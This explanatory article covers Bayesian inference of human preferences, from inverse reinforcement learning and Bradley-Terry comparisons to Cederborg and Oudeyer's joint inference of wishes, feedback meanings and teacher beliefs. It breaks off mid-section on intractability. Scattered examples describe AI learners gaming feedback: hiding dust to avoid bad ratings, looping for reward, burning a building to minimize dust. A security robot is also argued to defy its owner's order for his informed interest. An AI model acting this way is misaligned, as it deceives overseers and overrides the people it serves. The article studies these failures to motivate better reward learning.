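# Approximate Bayesian inference of human preferences when the exact posterior cannot be computed

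## Preferences, feedback and Bayesian updating

Bayesian preference inference is a way for a machine to infer what a person wants from what they do, such as driving a route, choosing between two draft answers, or pressing an emergency stop. The person is called the *teacher*, and the machine, which has to act on what it infers, is called the *learner*. The learner starts with many hypotheses about the teacher's preferences and assigns each one a probability. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much to raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the teacher's behavior well and lower the rest. This calculation is infeasible to do exactly for most realistic problems, so researchers approximate it.

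Each candidate account of the teacher's preferences is a *reward function*, which gives every state and action a number measuring how good it is for the teacher. The teacher's utility is the sum of these rewards over time. The approach draws on preference elicitation, an older problem in statistics. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) bases preference elicitation on two assumptions: people rank events from worse to better, and they choose the gamble with the highest average utility. Machine learning researchers call the task of inferring a reward function from behavior inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and finds good behavior.

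### States, actions and Q-values

Some actions are worth taking only because of what they make possible later. The standard model of decisions made over time is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

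Suppose the teacher stands at a street corner every morning. A left turn leads straight into a bakery, where the walk ends. A right turn leads into a lane that is worth nothing in itself, but one step further on lies a public garden. Let the bakery be worth 0.8 to this teacher, the garden 2, and let γ be 0.9. The left turn is then worth 0.8. The right turn is worth 0 now plus 0.9 × 2 one step later, which makes 1.8. These totals are *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards:

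$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Here s′ runs over the possible next states and a′ over the actions available there. The learner usually knows the states, actions and transitions, but not the reward function R.

### Why one best guess is not enough

More than one reward function can usually explain what a teacher did. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives an example with four states. The teacher keeps steering back to one state, and from there either stays in place (probability 0.4) or moves to one of two neighboring states (0.3 each). The teacher may value the first state for itself, or may value only one of the two neighbors and return to the first state because it leads there. At least three quite different reward functions therefore fit the behavior.

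Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of uncertainty about the reward function. Several reward functions can explain the same behavior equally well even after unlimited demonstrations, and having only limited demonstrations adds further uncertainty. They also note that deployed systems, including route planning in Google Maps, mostly learn a single estimate and discard the uncertainty.

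One way to break such ties is to use a rule that selects one reward function among those that fit. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) names two well-known rules, maximum margin and maximum entropy. The Bayesian alternative keeps all the reward functions that fit and assigns them probabilities. A learner can use those probabilities to avoid actions that would be terrible under some still-plausible reward function, or to ask the teacher about points where the candidates disagree.

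### Bayes' rule

Write R for a reward function and D for the data, that is, the feedback so far. Bayes' rule is

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\, P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(D \mid R')\, P(R')}$$

P(R) is the *prior*, the probability of R before any feedback. P(D | R) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a teacher with reward function R would produce the feedback D. P(R | D) is the *posterior*, the probability of R after the feedback. The denominator, or *normalizing constant*, sums prior times likelihood over every candidate R′ so that the posterior probabilities sum to 1. If the candidates form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum. The denominator is usually why the exact posterior cannot be computed.

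Return to the street corner and let the learner consider only two candidates. Under the "garden" hypothesis the numbers are those above, and the right turn beats the left by 1.8 to 0.8. Under the "bakery" hypothesis the bakery is worth 1.9 and the garden 1, so the left turn wins by 1.9 to 0.9. People do not always take the better option, so suppose that a teacher takes it 73% of the time. Both hypotheses start at 50%. On the first morning the teacher turns right, and the posterior probability of "garden" becomes

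$$\frac{0.73 \times 0.5}{0.73 \times 0.5 + 0.27 \times 0.5} = 0.73$$

If the teacher turns right again the next day, the learner uses 0.73 as its new prior and arrives at 0.88.

The prior matters most when feedback is scarce. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner that knows nothing, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior (both peak at zero) when most states probably have negligible reward. For planning tasks with a few valuable goals among many worthless states, they suggest a beta distribution that peaks at both ends of the range. In tests on simulated adventure games, they also used a prior under which similar states tend to have similar rewards. For example, if the player already holds the treasure chest, the reward is likely to be similar whether or not the door is locked.

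### From a posterior to an action

What should the learner do with its 73%? Decision theory's answer is to choose the action with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average of the action's value under each hypothesis, weighted by the posterior:

$$EU(a) = \sum_R P(R \mid D)\, V_R(a)$$

where V_R(a) is the value of action a to a teacher with reward function R. According to an entry on value learning at LessWrong, a discussion forum, Daniel Dewey proposed this design for advanced AI in 2011: in place of one fixed utility function, the agent holds a pool of possible ones and weighs each by its probability given what has happened so far.

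Suppose the learner is a household assistant with two options. It can plan a visit to the garden, worth 1.8 to a garden lover and 0.9 to a bakery lover, or buy an expensive, non-refundable season pass, worth 3 to a garden lover and −6 to a bakery lover. After the first morning, a learner that kept only its best guess would buy the pass, because 3 is more than 1.8. A learner that weighed both hypotheses would plan the visit, because the pass has an expected utility of 0.73 × 3 − 0.27 × 6 = 0.57 and the visit has 1.56. After the second morning, the learner is more confident in the same hypothesis, and the pass's expected utility rises to 1.92, against 1.69 for the visit, so buying the pass makes sense.

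Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner seeking the highest expected value can average the candidate reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and plan as if that average were the true reward function. This works because the value of any fixed plan is a linear function of the rewards. The theorem takes the posterior as given, so it does not account for the benefit of asking the teacher more questions. The learner also still needs a posterior, since the average depends on all the candidates. Ramachandran and Amir add that the single most probable reward function is a poor substitute for the average, because posteriors in these problems typically have several separate peaks.

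### Comparisons: the Bradley-Terry model

The 73% in the example came from a likelihood, and the likelihood is where a learner's assumptions about people enter. For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength pᵢ and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). With strengths in the form pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), where rᵢ is the item's score, this becomes

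$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one answer scores 1 point more than another, the judge prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A lead of 2 points gives 88%, and a tie gives 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons alone cannot reveal the absolute level of a reward. The textbook describes Bradley-Terry as the most common reward model in language model training. Developers normally fit it by maximum likelihood, which means they search for the one set of scores that makes the recorded choices most probable, instead of computing a posterior over possible scores.

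Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the model to behavior. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and took the score of a clip to be the sum of the rewards within it. They compared the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, because real people make mistakes at a steady rate, whereas a judge who follows the plain formula almost never errs when the gap is large. With this change, the probability that the judge prefers a clip with a 1-point lead is 71% instead of 73%, and no lead raises it above 95%.

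### Demonstrations: Boltzmann-rational choice

In a demonstration the teacher picks from all the available actions at each step, and what counts is the long-run value of each action. The standard likelihood replaces scores with Q-values:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

A teacher who chooses this way is *Boltzmann-rational*, and β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as β grows the teacher gets closer to always taking the best action. At the street corner, the Q-values of the two turns differ by 1 under either hypothesis, so a teacher with β = 1 takes the better turn 73% of the time, the figure used in the example. This rises to 88% with β = 2 and to above 99% with β = 5.

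For a whole demonstration, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the individual actions. This assumes that the teacher is trying to collect reward throughout, is not exploring, and follows the same policy from start to finish. The probabilities of chance events along the way, such as where a slippery step ended, are the same under every reward function, so they cancel out of Bayes' rule, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis show.

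β and the size of the rewards are hard to tell apart, since doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the formula as doubling β. Many researchers simply set β to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested what that habit costs. In small grid worlds they cut the space of reward functions down to 1,000 candidates, few enough for exact Bayesian updating. They then compared a learner with β = 1, a learner that knew the true β, and a learner that estimated β beforehand from a simulated teacher pursuing four known reward functions, with five pieces of feedback on each. When the feedback was very noisy, the learner with an estimated β inferred rewards far better than the one with the default, and it nearly matched the learner that knew the truth.

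Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. In the street corner example, suppose a garden lover turns left one morning out of absent-mindedness. That turn multiplies the odds of "bakery" by 2.7 if the learner assumes β = 1, but by 148 if it assumes β = 5, which leaves it almost certain of something false. Ghosal and colleagues proved more generally that whenever the teacher makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially in β. Too low a β mostly makes the learner slow to commit, so they advise anyone without a good estimate to err on the low side.

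### Other feedback as choices from a set

The two formulas are nearly the same, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built a general account on the resemblance. They treat a piece of feedback as a choice c that the teacher makes from a set of options C, often without anyone having listed the options. A second ingredient, the grounding function ψ, translates each option into something the robot could do, because a reward function can score a robot's path but not a sentence or a button press. When each option corresponds to a single path, the likelihood is

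$$P(c \mid R, C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}}$$

where R(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the path that c stands for. If an option corresponds to several possible paths, their average reward takes its place.

| Feedback | Options open to the teacher | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on show | The path itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the teacher could have taken | The path itself |
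| Off switch | Press it, or do nothing | Stopping here for good, or the robot's planned path |
| Instruction in words | Every instruction the teacher might have given | Any path that fits the words, all equally likely |
| Reward or punishment | Reward, or punish | What the robot did, or what the teacher had expected |
| State of the room | Every state the room could be in | Any past behavior that would have led to it |

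A learner can infer more from feedback by considering the options the person didn't choose. If someone switches off a robot that is crossing a rug, the learner can treat this as a comparison in which "stay here" beat "cross the rug", and apply the lesson to other rugs. Considering the options also prevents absurdly literal readings of instructions. A robot that stands still forever obeys "Do not go into the water", but a teacher who wanted it to stand still would have used different words.

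Jeon and colleagues also offer a reason for the exponential form. If all we know about a teacher is that their choices fall short of the best possible reward by a given amount on average, the Boltzmann formula gives the maximum-entropy distribution, which requires no further assumptions. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

The learner has to guess the set C whenever the options are implicit, and a wrong guess can distort its inference. Suppose the street corner has a third turn that leads to a second garden, as good as the first and equally far away. With β = 1, a garden lover would turn right 42% of the time and a bakery lover 21%, so one right turn should raise the probability of "garden" from 50% to only 67%. A learner that overlooks the third turn would still raise it to 73%. The authors acknowledge this danger and do not expect every kind of feedback to fit the scheme.

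If the feedback model fits and the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function, the learner can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods, each with its own rationality parameter β. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations taught the learner most at the start, and comparisons were better for refinement later. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order depends on the teacher, because comparisons carry more information than demonstrations when β is low.

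*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tests six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, from walking robots to highway driving. Ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description all yielded usable reward functions, and the descriptions generally did best. But software generated the feedback from the true reward function, so the experiments show how much each format can convey but provide almost no evidence about whether people choose as the formula assumes.

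People sometimes act to show others their goal, not only to reach it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) asked 60 online participants to move to one of three goals on a grid. Half only had to reach the goal, while the other half had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often, out of three tries, a participant took the route that revealed the goal early. The average was 1.82 among those who were showing and 1.05 among those who were only doing. In a second experiment, with safe and dangerous colored tiles, people who were showing made detours across every safe color and even walked in loops, which is wasteful for anyone who just wants to finish. Ho and colleagues explain this behavior by modeling a teacher who uses Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann formula to work out what an observer would infer from each path, then favors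 the paths that would lead the observer to the right reward function.

A standard learner that mistakes such a detour for ordinary behavior uses the wrong likelihood. The mistake did no harm in these experiments, where a conventional algorithm recovered the rewards better from people showing a task than from people simply doing it. It may do harm elsewhere, which is a reason for the learner to also infer the link between preferences and feedback, and the teacher's beliefs about the world.

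## Inferring wishes, signals and beliefs together

To infer a teacher's preferences from a button press or a smile, a learner needs a *feedback mapping*, a possibly random rule that turns what the teacher wants and believes into something observable. The Boltzmann formula and the Bradley-Terry model are both feedback mappings. A learner that uses either one assumes in advance what the feedback means, except perhaps for the value of β. *A social learning formalism* (Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2014) drops that assumption. Its learner has to infer what the teacher wants, how the teacher's signals relate to those wishes, and what the teacher believes is going on. These beliefs make up the *teacher's world model*, which may be false. One complete guess about wishes, signals and beliefs is a *joint hypothesis*.

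Cederborg and Oudeyer build up the problem in seven steps. They start in a toy world with a mathematical definition of success and remove one simplification at a time until the learner faces a real person in an ordinary home.

| Step | Simplification removed | What the learner has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | The teacher's utility function u* |
| 2 | The learner knows the feedback mapping Ω | u* and Ω |
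| 3 | The data set is fixed | u* and Ω, by choosing informative actions |
| 4 | The teacher sees the world perfectly | Also the teacher's world model |
| 5 | The learner sees the world perfectly | Also the state of the world |
| 6 | The learner knows how common each Ω is | Also a prior over feedback mappings |
| 7 | The teacher has a utility function | What an informed version of the teacher would want |

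### A known feedback mapping

In step one, the learner and the teacher both see the state of the world s and the learner's action α. The teacher responds with a signal f, such as a demonstration, a spoken comment, a number or a glance at an important object. The utility function u* assigns each state-action pair a number that includes all future consequences, so it resembles a Q-value more than a one-step reward. The feedback mapping Ω takes the situation, the history h of earlier interactions and the utility function, and returns a probability for every possible signal.

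The history matters because teachers often respond to trends. In one of Cederborg and Oudeyer's examples, the teacher's rating equals the utility of the current action minus the average utility of the learner's previous six actions. In another, the teacher demonstrates the task perfectly 80% of the time and otherwise acts at random. If the learner knows these probabilities, it can still apply Bayes' rule to the candidate utility functions as before. It then outputs a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. The policy's score is the expected value of u* when it runs in a randomly drawn state.

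A kitchen robot can put clean cups on the shelf (action A) or in the cupboard (action B). Its teacher wants A or B, with probability 0.5 each, and presses plus or minus after each attempt. Suppose the robot knows that the teacher uses the buttons to show approval, pressing plus with probability 0.9 after the wanted action and 0.1 after the unwanted one. The robot does A and sees a plus. The probability of a plus after A is 0.9 if the teacher wants A, and 0.5 when averaged over the two possible wishes, so the probability that the teacher wants A rises by a factor of 1.8, from 0.5 to 0.9.

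### An unknown feedback mapping

People do not always use buttons to show approval. In experiments by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, which Cederborg and Oudeyer cite, people sometimes rewarded a robot in a bad state to encourage it. They also gave more positive than negative feedback from the start, before the robot was doing well. *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017), a survey of the field, describes another test in which an agent walked into a bad location and then took a series of good steps back to where it had started. People tended to give more positive than negative feedback over the whole loop, so a learner that simply added up its rewards would have a reason to repeat the loop.

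In step two the learner therefore no longer knows Ω. It knows only the distribution from which Ω comes, and it has to score every pair of utility function and feedback mapping:

$$P(u_m, \Omega_n \mid f) \propto P(u_m)\,P(\Omega_n)\,P(f \mid s,\alpha,h,u_m,\Omega_n)$$

The kitchen robot considers two mappings. Under "approval", with prior probability 0.7, the teacher presses the buttons as before. Under "encouragement", with prior probability 0.3, the teacher presses plus with probability 0.5 after the wanted action and, to cheer the robot up, with probability 0.8 after the unwanted one. The robot does A and sees a plus.

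| Joint hypothesis | Prior | Probability of plus after A | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A, approval | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 | 0.58 |
| Wants A, encouragement | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.14 |
| Wants B, approval | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.06 |
| Wants B, encouragement | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.120 | 0.22 |

The normalizing constant is the sum of the fourth column, 0.545. Adding up the rows in which the teacher wants A gives

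$$P(\text{wants A}) = \frac{0.315 + 0.075}{0.545} = 0.72$$

and adding up the "approval" rows gives

$$P(\text{approval}) = \frac{0.315 + 0.035}{0.545} = 0.64$$

A robot that was sure of "approval" would have given "wants A" a probability of 0.90, while one that was sure of "encouragement" would have given it 0.38, because a plus from an encouraging teacher suggests that something went wrong. The plus lowers the probability of "approval" from 0.70 to 0.64 because, averaged over what the teacher might want, a plus has probability 0.65 under "encouragement" and only 0.5 under "approval".

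The teacher's wish and the mapping were independent before the press, but now they are dependent. If the teacher wants A, the probability of "approval" is 0.315/0.390, or 0.81. If the teacher wants B, it is 0.035/0.155, or 0.23, because a plus after the wrong action suggests encouragement much more than approval.

The robot therefore has to store all four joint probabilities. If it kept only the two totals, 0.72 and 0.64, and multiplied them, it would assign "wants A, approval" a probability of 0.46 instead of 0.58. If it then did A again and saw a second plus, it would assign "wants A" a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.76. This overestimate arises because the robot would treat the two presses as more independent than they are, when a single habit of encouragement could explain both.

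### A slip in the published equations

In their text, Cederborg and Oudeyer describe the calculation above: compute a posterior for each pair, then sum the pairs that share a utility function or a mapping. For mappings, the correct formula is

$$P(\Omega_n \mid f) = \frac{\sum_m P(\Omega_n)\,P(u_m)\,P(f \mid u_m,\Omega_n)}{\sum_{n'}\sum_m P(\Omega_{n'})\,P(u_m)\,P(f \mid u_m,\Omega_{n'})}$$

with the situation and history left out for brevity. The printed equation has an additional P(Ωₙ) in front of the sum, and the matching factor in the denominator, so it counts the prior twice:

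$$\frac{P(\Omega_n)\sum_m P(\Omega_n)\,P(u_m)\,P(f \mid u_m,\Omega_n)}{\sum_{n'} P(\Omega_{n'})\sum_m P(\Omega_{n'})\,P(u_m)\,P(f \mid u_m,\Omega_{n'})}$$

In the kitchen example, the printed equation gives "approval" a weight of 0.7 × 0.350 = 0.245 and "encouragement" a weight of 0.3 × 0.195 = 0.0585. The plus should slightly lower the probability of "approval", from 0.70 to 0.64, but the printed equation raises it to 0.81. (The probability of "approval" given that the teacher wants A is also 0.81, but this is a coincidence.) The error is easier to see with a signal that is equally likely under every hypothesis. Such a signal should leave "approval" at 0.70, but the printed equation raises it to 0.84.

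The equations for utility functions and for a continuous range of mappings have the same extra factor. In this example, the factor doesn't change the result for "wants A", because both utilities have a prior of 0.5 and it cancels. This looks like a notation error, since the surrounding text is right, but implementing the formulas as printed will produce a learner that gives its initial assumptions more weight with each update.

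### Rereading old feedback

Keeping the joint probabilities also lets the robot reinterpret old feedback. Suppose the same teacher later asks for a glass of water, in words the robot understands perfectly. The robot spills the water, and the teacher presses plus. The probability of this response was 0.1 under "approval" and 0.8 under "encouragement". If the teacher uses the buttons in the same way for both tasks, the robot should multiply the four weights in the table by these numbers. The probability of "approval" drops to 0.18, and the probability that the teacher wants the cups on the shelf drops from 0.72 to 0.48. The robot has received no new feedback about cups, but the old plus now seems more likely to have been encouragement.

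Cederborg and Oudeyer are most interested in this kind of learning. A learner that understands demonstrations reasonably well can use them to master one task. It can then check its records for which comments, facial expressions and button presses accompanied good performance, and use what it finds to learn harder tasks. They compare this to a robot that maps a building while working out its own position, where a better map improves the position estimate and a better position estimate improves the map. Their approximate algorithms alternate between the two unknowns in the same way.

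Some alignment researchers argue more generally that a learner should treat no feedback as certainly correct, and should also learn how to interpret it. Teachers mislabel examples, demonstrations go wrong, and rules that people state confidently have exceptions. One remedy is to treat every signal as uncertain, for instance by letting the teacher mark a label as 90% sure or by assuming a fixed error rate. This keeps the learner from overreacting to a single mistake, but it doesn't let the learner revise its interpretation of the signal.

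In the kitchen robot example, the teacher presses plus with probability 0.78 after the wanted action and 0.31 after the unwanted one, averaged over the two mappings. A robot that treated the button as a noisy signal with these fixed rates would also arrive at 0.72 after the first plus. But it would stay at 0.72 after the spilled water, because it has no hypothesis under which the earlier plus meant something else. To recover from a systematic misunderstanding, a learner needs to consider several possible meanings for each kind of feedback. For example, a polite colleague who calls a plan "interesting" may mean it as praise or as a warning, and the listener has to learn which from how that colleague talks about other plans.

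### Choosing what to try

So far the learner has worked with the data it was given. In step three, it chooses its own actions to gather information. Success still depends only on the final policy, so wrong actions during learning are not penalized.

After the first plus, the kitchen robot could do A again or try B. If it repeats A, the probability of "wants A" becomes 0.76 after a plus and 0.55 after a minus. If it tries B, the probability becomes 0.50 after a plus and 0.82 after a minus. Trying B is more informative because it better distinguishes the two leading hypotheses, an approving teacher who wants A and an encouraging teacher who wants B. Both would probably press plus after another A (with probability 0.9 and 0.8), but after B those probabilities drop to 0.1 and 0.5.

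Repeating an action is sometimes the better test. Cederborg and Oudeyer describe a learner that cannot tell whether its teacher rewards good performance or improvement. If the learner repeats an action exactly several times, a teacher who rewards performance should keep giving the same rating, while a teacher who rewards improvement should stop giving high ones.

The mapping Ω also covers changes in the teacher's engagement. Teachers may stop responding because the learner already knows the task, seems unable to learn, or has become boring. An action that is informative now can therefore be a bad choice if it makes the teacher lose interest. Computing the exact value of a single action requires averaging over every pair of hypotheses and every possible response, which Cederborg and Oudeyer describe as completely intractable.

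### A teacher who misses things

In step four the teacher no longer sees everything. The teacher's signals now depend on a world model w, the teacher's best guess about the state of the world and what the learner did. The learner has to estimate how the teacher forms this guess, using the actual state s and observations z of the teacher, such as a camera image that shows which way the teacher is looking. Cederborg and Oudeyer call this process V, so that

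$$w = V(z, s), \qquad f \sim \Omega(w, h, u^*)$$

where the second expression means that Ω gives the distribution of the signal f.

The utility function also changes, to u*(w, s, α), because a teacher can care about the world, about what they believe, or about both. Someone may want dust removed from an apartment, or may only want the place to look clean before guests arrive. If a robot sweeps the dust under the rug while nobody is watching and then gets a positive rating for the tidy room, it cannot tell which of these the teacher wants. Cederborg and Oudeyer propose that the robot wait until the teacher is looking before it sweeps the dust under the rug. A robot built to maximize positive ratings would have the opposite incentive, because sweeping in secret avoids the risk of a bad rating.

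In the kitchen, let there be a 0.2 chance that the teacher did not see where the cups went, and suppose that a teacher who missed it presses plus or minus at random. Each probability p of a plus in the table becomes 0.8p + 0.2 × 0.5:

| Joint hypothesis, averaged over whether the teacher saw | Probability of plus after A | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Wants A, approval | 0.82 | 0.287 |
| Wants A, encouragement | 0.50 | 0.075 |
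| Wants B, approval | 0.18 | 0.063 |
| Wants B, encouragement | 0.74 | 0.111 |

The weights now sum to 0.536, and the probability of "wants A" after one plus is 0.362/0.536, or 0.68 instead of 0.72. There are eight joint hypotheses, since each row covers a teacher who saw the action and one who did not. The plus reveals little about whether the teacher was paying attention, lowering the probability that the teacher missed the action only from 0.20 to 0.19. A camera would be much more useful. If it showed the teacher watching, the probability of "wants A" would return to 0.72. If it showed the teacher in another room, the press would carry no information about the wish, and the probability would stay at 0.50.

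### Why the answer is well defined

Cederborg and Oudeyer state that the inference problem is still well defined for any finite data set, even when the teacher is imperfectly informed. They assume known distributions over the utility function, the feedback mapping, and the way the teacher forms a world model, which together give every joint hypothesis a prior probability. Each hypothesis also determines how likely the recorded signals were, so Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which determines the expected utility of every policy. The best policy is one with the highest expected utility. Including the teacher's world model adds hypotheses but does not change the argument, because the learner can treat the whole chain from the real world, through the teacher's beliefs, to the signal as one large feedback mapping and use the equations from step two.

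A problem can be well defined even if no one can compute the answer. Cederborg and Oudeyer point out that the problem was already intractable before step four. They gain a precise statement of what an approximate method is supposed to approximate.

Even a large amount of data may not reveal what the teacher wants, because some pairs of utility function and mapping predict exactly the same feedback. For example, a contrary teacher might press plus with probability 0.9 after the unwanted action and 0.1 after the wanted one. A contrary teacher who wants B then behaves just like an approving teacher who wants A, whatever the robot does. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.95 for "approval" and 0.05 for "contrary", then after thousands of presses that favor A it will believe with probability 0.95 that the teacher wants A, and further presses will not change that. Cederborg and Oudeyer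 note that in such cases the learner can only average the competing utility functions according to their prior probabilities. More data will never outweigh the prior here, whereas more mornings would eventually have done so in the street corner example.

### A learner without perfect sensors or a given prior

In step five, the learner no longer sees the world perfectly and has only sensor readings. This changes little in theory, because the learner was already using the world state mainly as evidence about what the teacher perceived. But in practice it adds new explanations for puzzling feedback. If a teacher praises an action one day and criticizes what seems to be the same action the next, a learner with poor sensors may have misheard one of the comments, misjudged the state of the world, or overlooked a feature that made the two actions different.

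None of these explanations is available in the simplified world of the earlier steps, so the inconsistency must come from the teacher. The teacher may have missed an object, seen only the end of the action, rewarded improvement, or tried to encourage a robot that had failed many times. Cederborg and Oudeyer give this as a reason for studying simplified setups, because with noisy sensors it is natural to blame the noise and never examine the teacher's role.

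Step six removes the known distribution over feedback mappings, which strongly affects the result in the example. If the prior probability of "approval" were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the same plus after A would put the probability of "wants A" at only 0.51. One remedy is for a robot that has worked for many people to estimate how common encouragement is among them and use this as its prior for the next person. But the robot then needs a prior over possible distributions, and that prior also needs a source. Cederborg and Oudeyer reply that any learner's initial hypotheses and update rules already imply some prior, although working it out would be intractable and of no practical use to the learner.

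The argument that no feedback is perfect also applies to the learner's assumptions about feedback. If those assumptions may be wrong, the learner should be able to learn better ones, but the rules by which it learns them may be wrong too. Each additional level of learning can correct mistakes in the level below, but it also adds new assumptions. People can only comment on the first few levels, so what the learner learns at one level would have to carry over to others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is useful at almost every level.

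A learner probably doesn't need to go that far. People often reason worse about abstract rules for interpretation than about concrete cases, so their advice about those rules may be poor. An interpretation may also lead to good results without being correct in every detail. A language model trained with a crude feedback formula may learn to interpret instructions more sensibly than the formula does.

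Adding levels cannot make the hypotheses complete either. Cederborg argues in his survey that no interpretation a programmer can implement will describe a real person perfectly, though some are much better than others. In his example, a teacher eats candy in front of the television. If a robot models this as skilled pursuit of a goal with some random error, it may conclude that the teacher wants damaged teeth, and look for more efficient ways to damage them. More data on when the teacher eats candy would not help, because the robot has misunderstood how the behavior relates to what the teacher wants. Cederborg also warns that standard protections against overfitting can fail if they assume that one of the hypotheses is true.

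### Informed preferences

The first six steps assume that the teacher has a utility function u*. But Cederborg notes in the survey that real people have no access to a well-defined function that covers everything they care about, so step seven drops u*. This changes nothing for the learner, which never observed u* and can still use utility functions in its model of the teacher. However, its success now needs another definition.

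Cederborg and Oudeyer define success by the teacher's *informed preferences*. For any choice the learner faces, Σ is the set of things the teacher does not know or understand but would consider relevant if made aware of them. Σ may include facts, concepts, side effects and alternative strategies. The informed teacher is the person who would result from acquiring everything in Σ. The informed preferences are this person's ranking of the learner's available actions by what would be best for the actual, uninformed teacher. *A Formal Approach to Social Learning*, a thesis that presents the same formalism, gives the example of a teacher who is delighted with a freshly cleaned apartment but would object to the robot's methods on learning that the noise had disturbed the neighbors.

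In a longer example, a man called Steve expects Bill to break into his building. Steve wants revenge on Bill and has bought an expensive security robot to film the crime. A masked burglar drives a truck through the door. The robot sees that the burglar is much taller than Bill, so it hides, sets off the alarm and sends Steve a video feed. Steve orders it to get a picture of Bill's face, gives it a huge negative rating for hiding, and tells it to move forward. If it obeys, the burglar will see it and steal it, and the pictures will be useless for Steve's revenge. If Steve knew this, he might well prefer the robot to stay hidden, despite his command and the bad rating.

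The informed Steve should judge what is best for the uninformed Steve, rather than what he would want for himself, because the two may want different things. Suppose that Steve can only discover that the burglar isn't Bill if the robot moves, and that discovering this matters most to him. The informed Steve already knows it, so for himself he would care only about saving the robot. The real Steve still needs to find out, and that may be worth losing the robot.

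The definition inherits two standard philosophical problems, which Vallinder lists in a thesis outline on extrapolating people's preferences: how to characterize full information, and in what sense the informed preferences are still the same person's. Σ is a partial answer to the first, because it includes only what the teacher would consider relevant. The second is harder. Cederborg and Oudeyer acknowledge that if Steve understood enough cognitive science to see why he wants revenge, he might stop wanting it, and that if he learned about overcrowded prisons, he might no longer want Bill in one. It is debatable whether the resulting preferences are Steve's. They might also depend on the order in which he learned these things, since each new idea can change what he considers relevant next, and the definition gives no rule for choosing an order.

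Up to step six, some number measured how well the learner did, even if nobody could observe it. Without u*, no such number exists, and the best solution to the inference problem is no longer guaranteed to be the best action for the teacher. One can still treat the learner's initial hypotheses as a prior over informed preferences and apply Bayes' rule, and the result will be optimal given those assumptions. But if the assumptions are wrong, a learner can do the inference perfectly and still act against the teacher's informed preferences.

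Cederborg and Oudeyer accept this drawback because they think a precise success criterion only hides the problem. A robot that minimizes dust could get a perfect score by burning the building down. Someone would then have to decide whether minimizing dust was the right criterion, a judgment that can't be reduced to a formula. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest that experimenters instead choose tasks in which success is relatively easy to observe, and that learners also consider this when choosing actions.

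## Why the exact posterior cannot be computed

Cederborg and Oudeyer point out that the learner's inference problem is both well defined and intractable. These two claims are easy to confuse with each other and with a third, that the posterior has a closed form. A posterior is *well defined* if the prior and the likelihood determine it, which requires a finite, nonzero normalizing constant. It has a *closed form* if one can write it, including the constant, as an explicit formula in standard functions. It is *computable in reasonable time* if some algorithm reaches the required accuracy while the answer is still useful.

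In the table, a weight is a number that says how much the teacher cares about some feature of an option.

| What the learner has to infer | Well defined? | Closed form? | Computable in reasonable time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, from one comparison, with a flat prior over all real numbers | No, the constant is infinite | – | – |
| One weight, from one numerical rating with Gaussian noise, with a Gaussian prior | Yes | Yes | Yes |
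| One weight, from two comparisons, with a Gaussian prior | Yes | None known | Yes, almost instantly |
| Twenty parameters with ten possible levels each | Yes | Yes, an explicit sum | No, the sum has 10²⁰ terms |

The last two rows show that a closed form is neither necessary nor sufficient for computing an answer quickly. Five obstacles can keep a learner from computing a well-defined posterior, and most realistic learners face several at once.

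### Joint hypotheses multiply

If the learner considers M utility functions, N feedback mappings and K ways in which the teacher might form beliefs, the normalizing constant is

$$P(D) = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(u_m)\,P(\Omega_n)\,P(V_k)\,P(D \mid u_m,\Omega_n,V_k)$$

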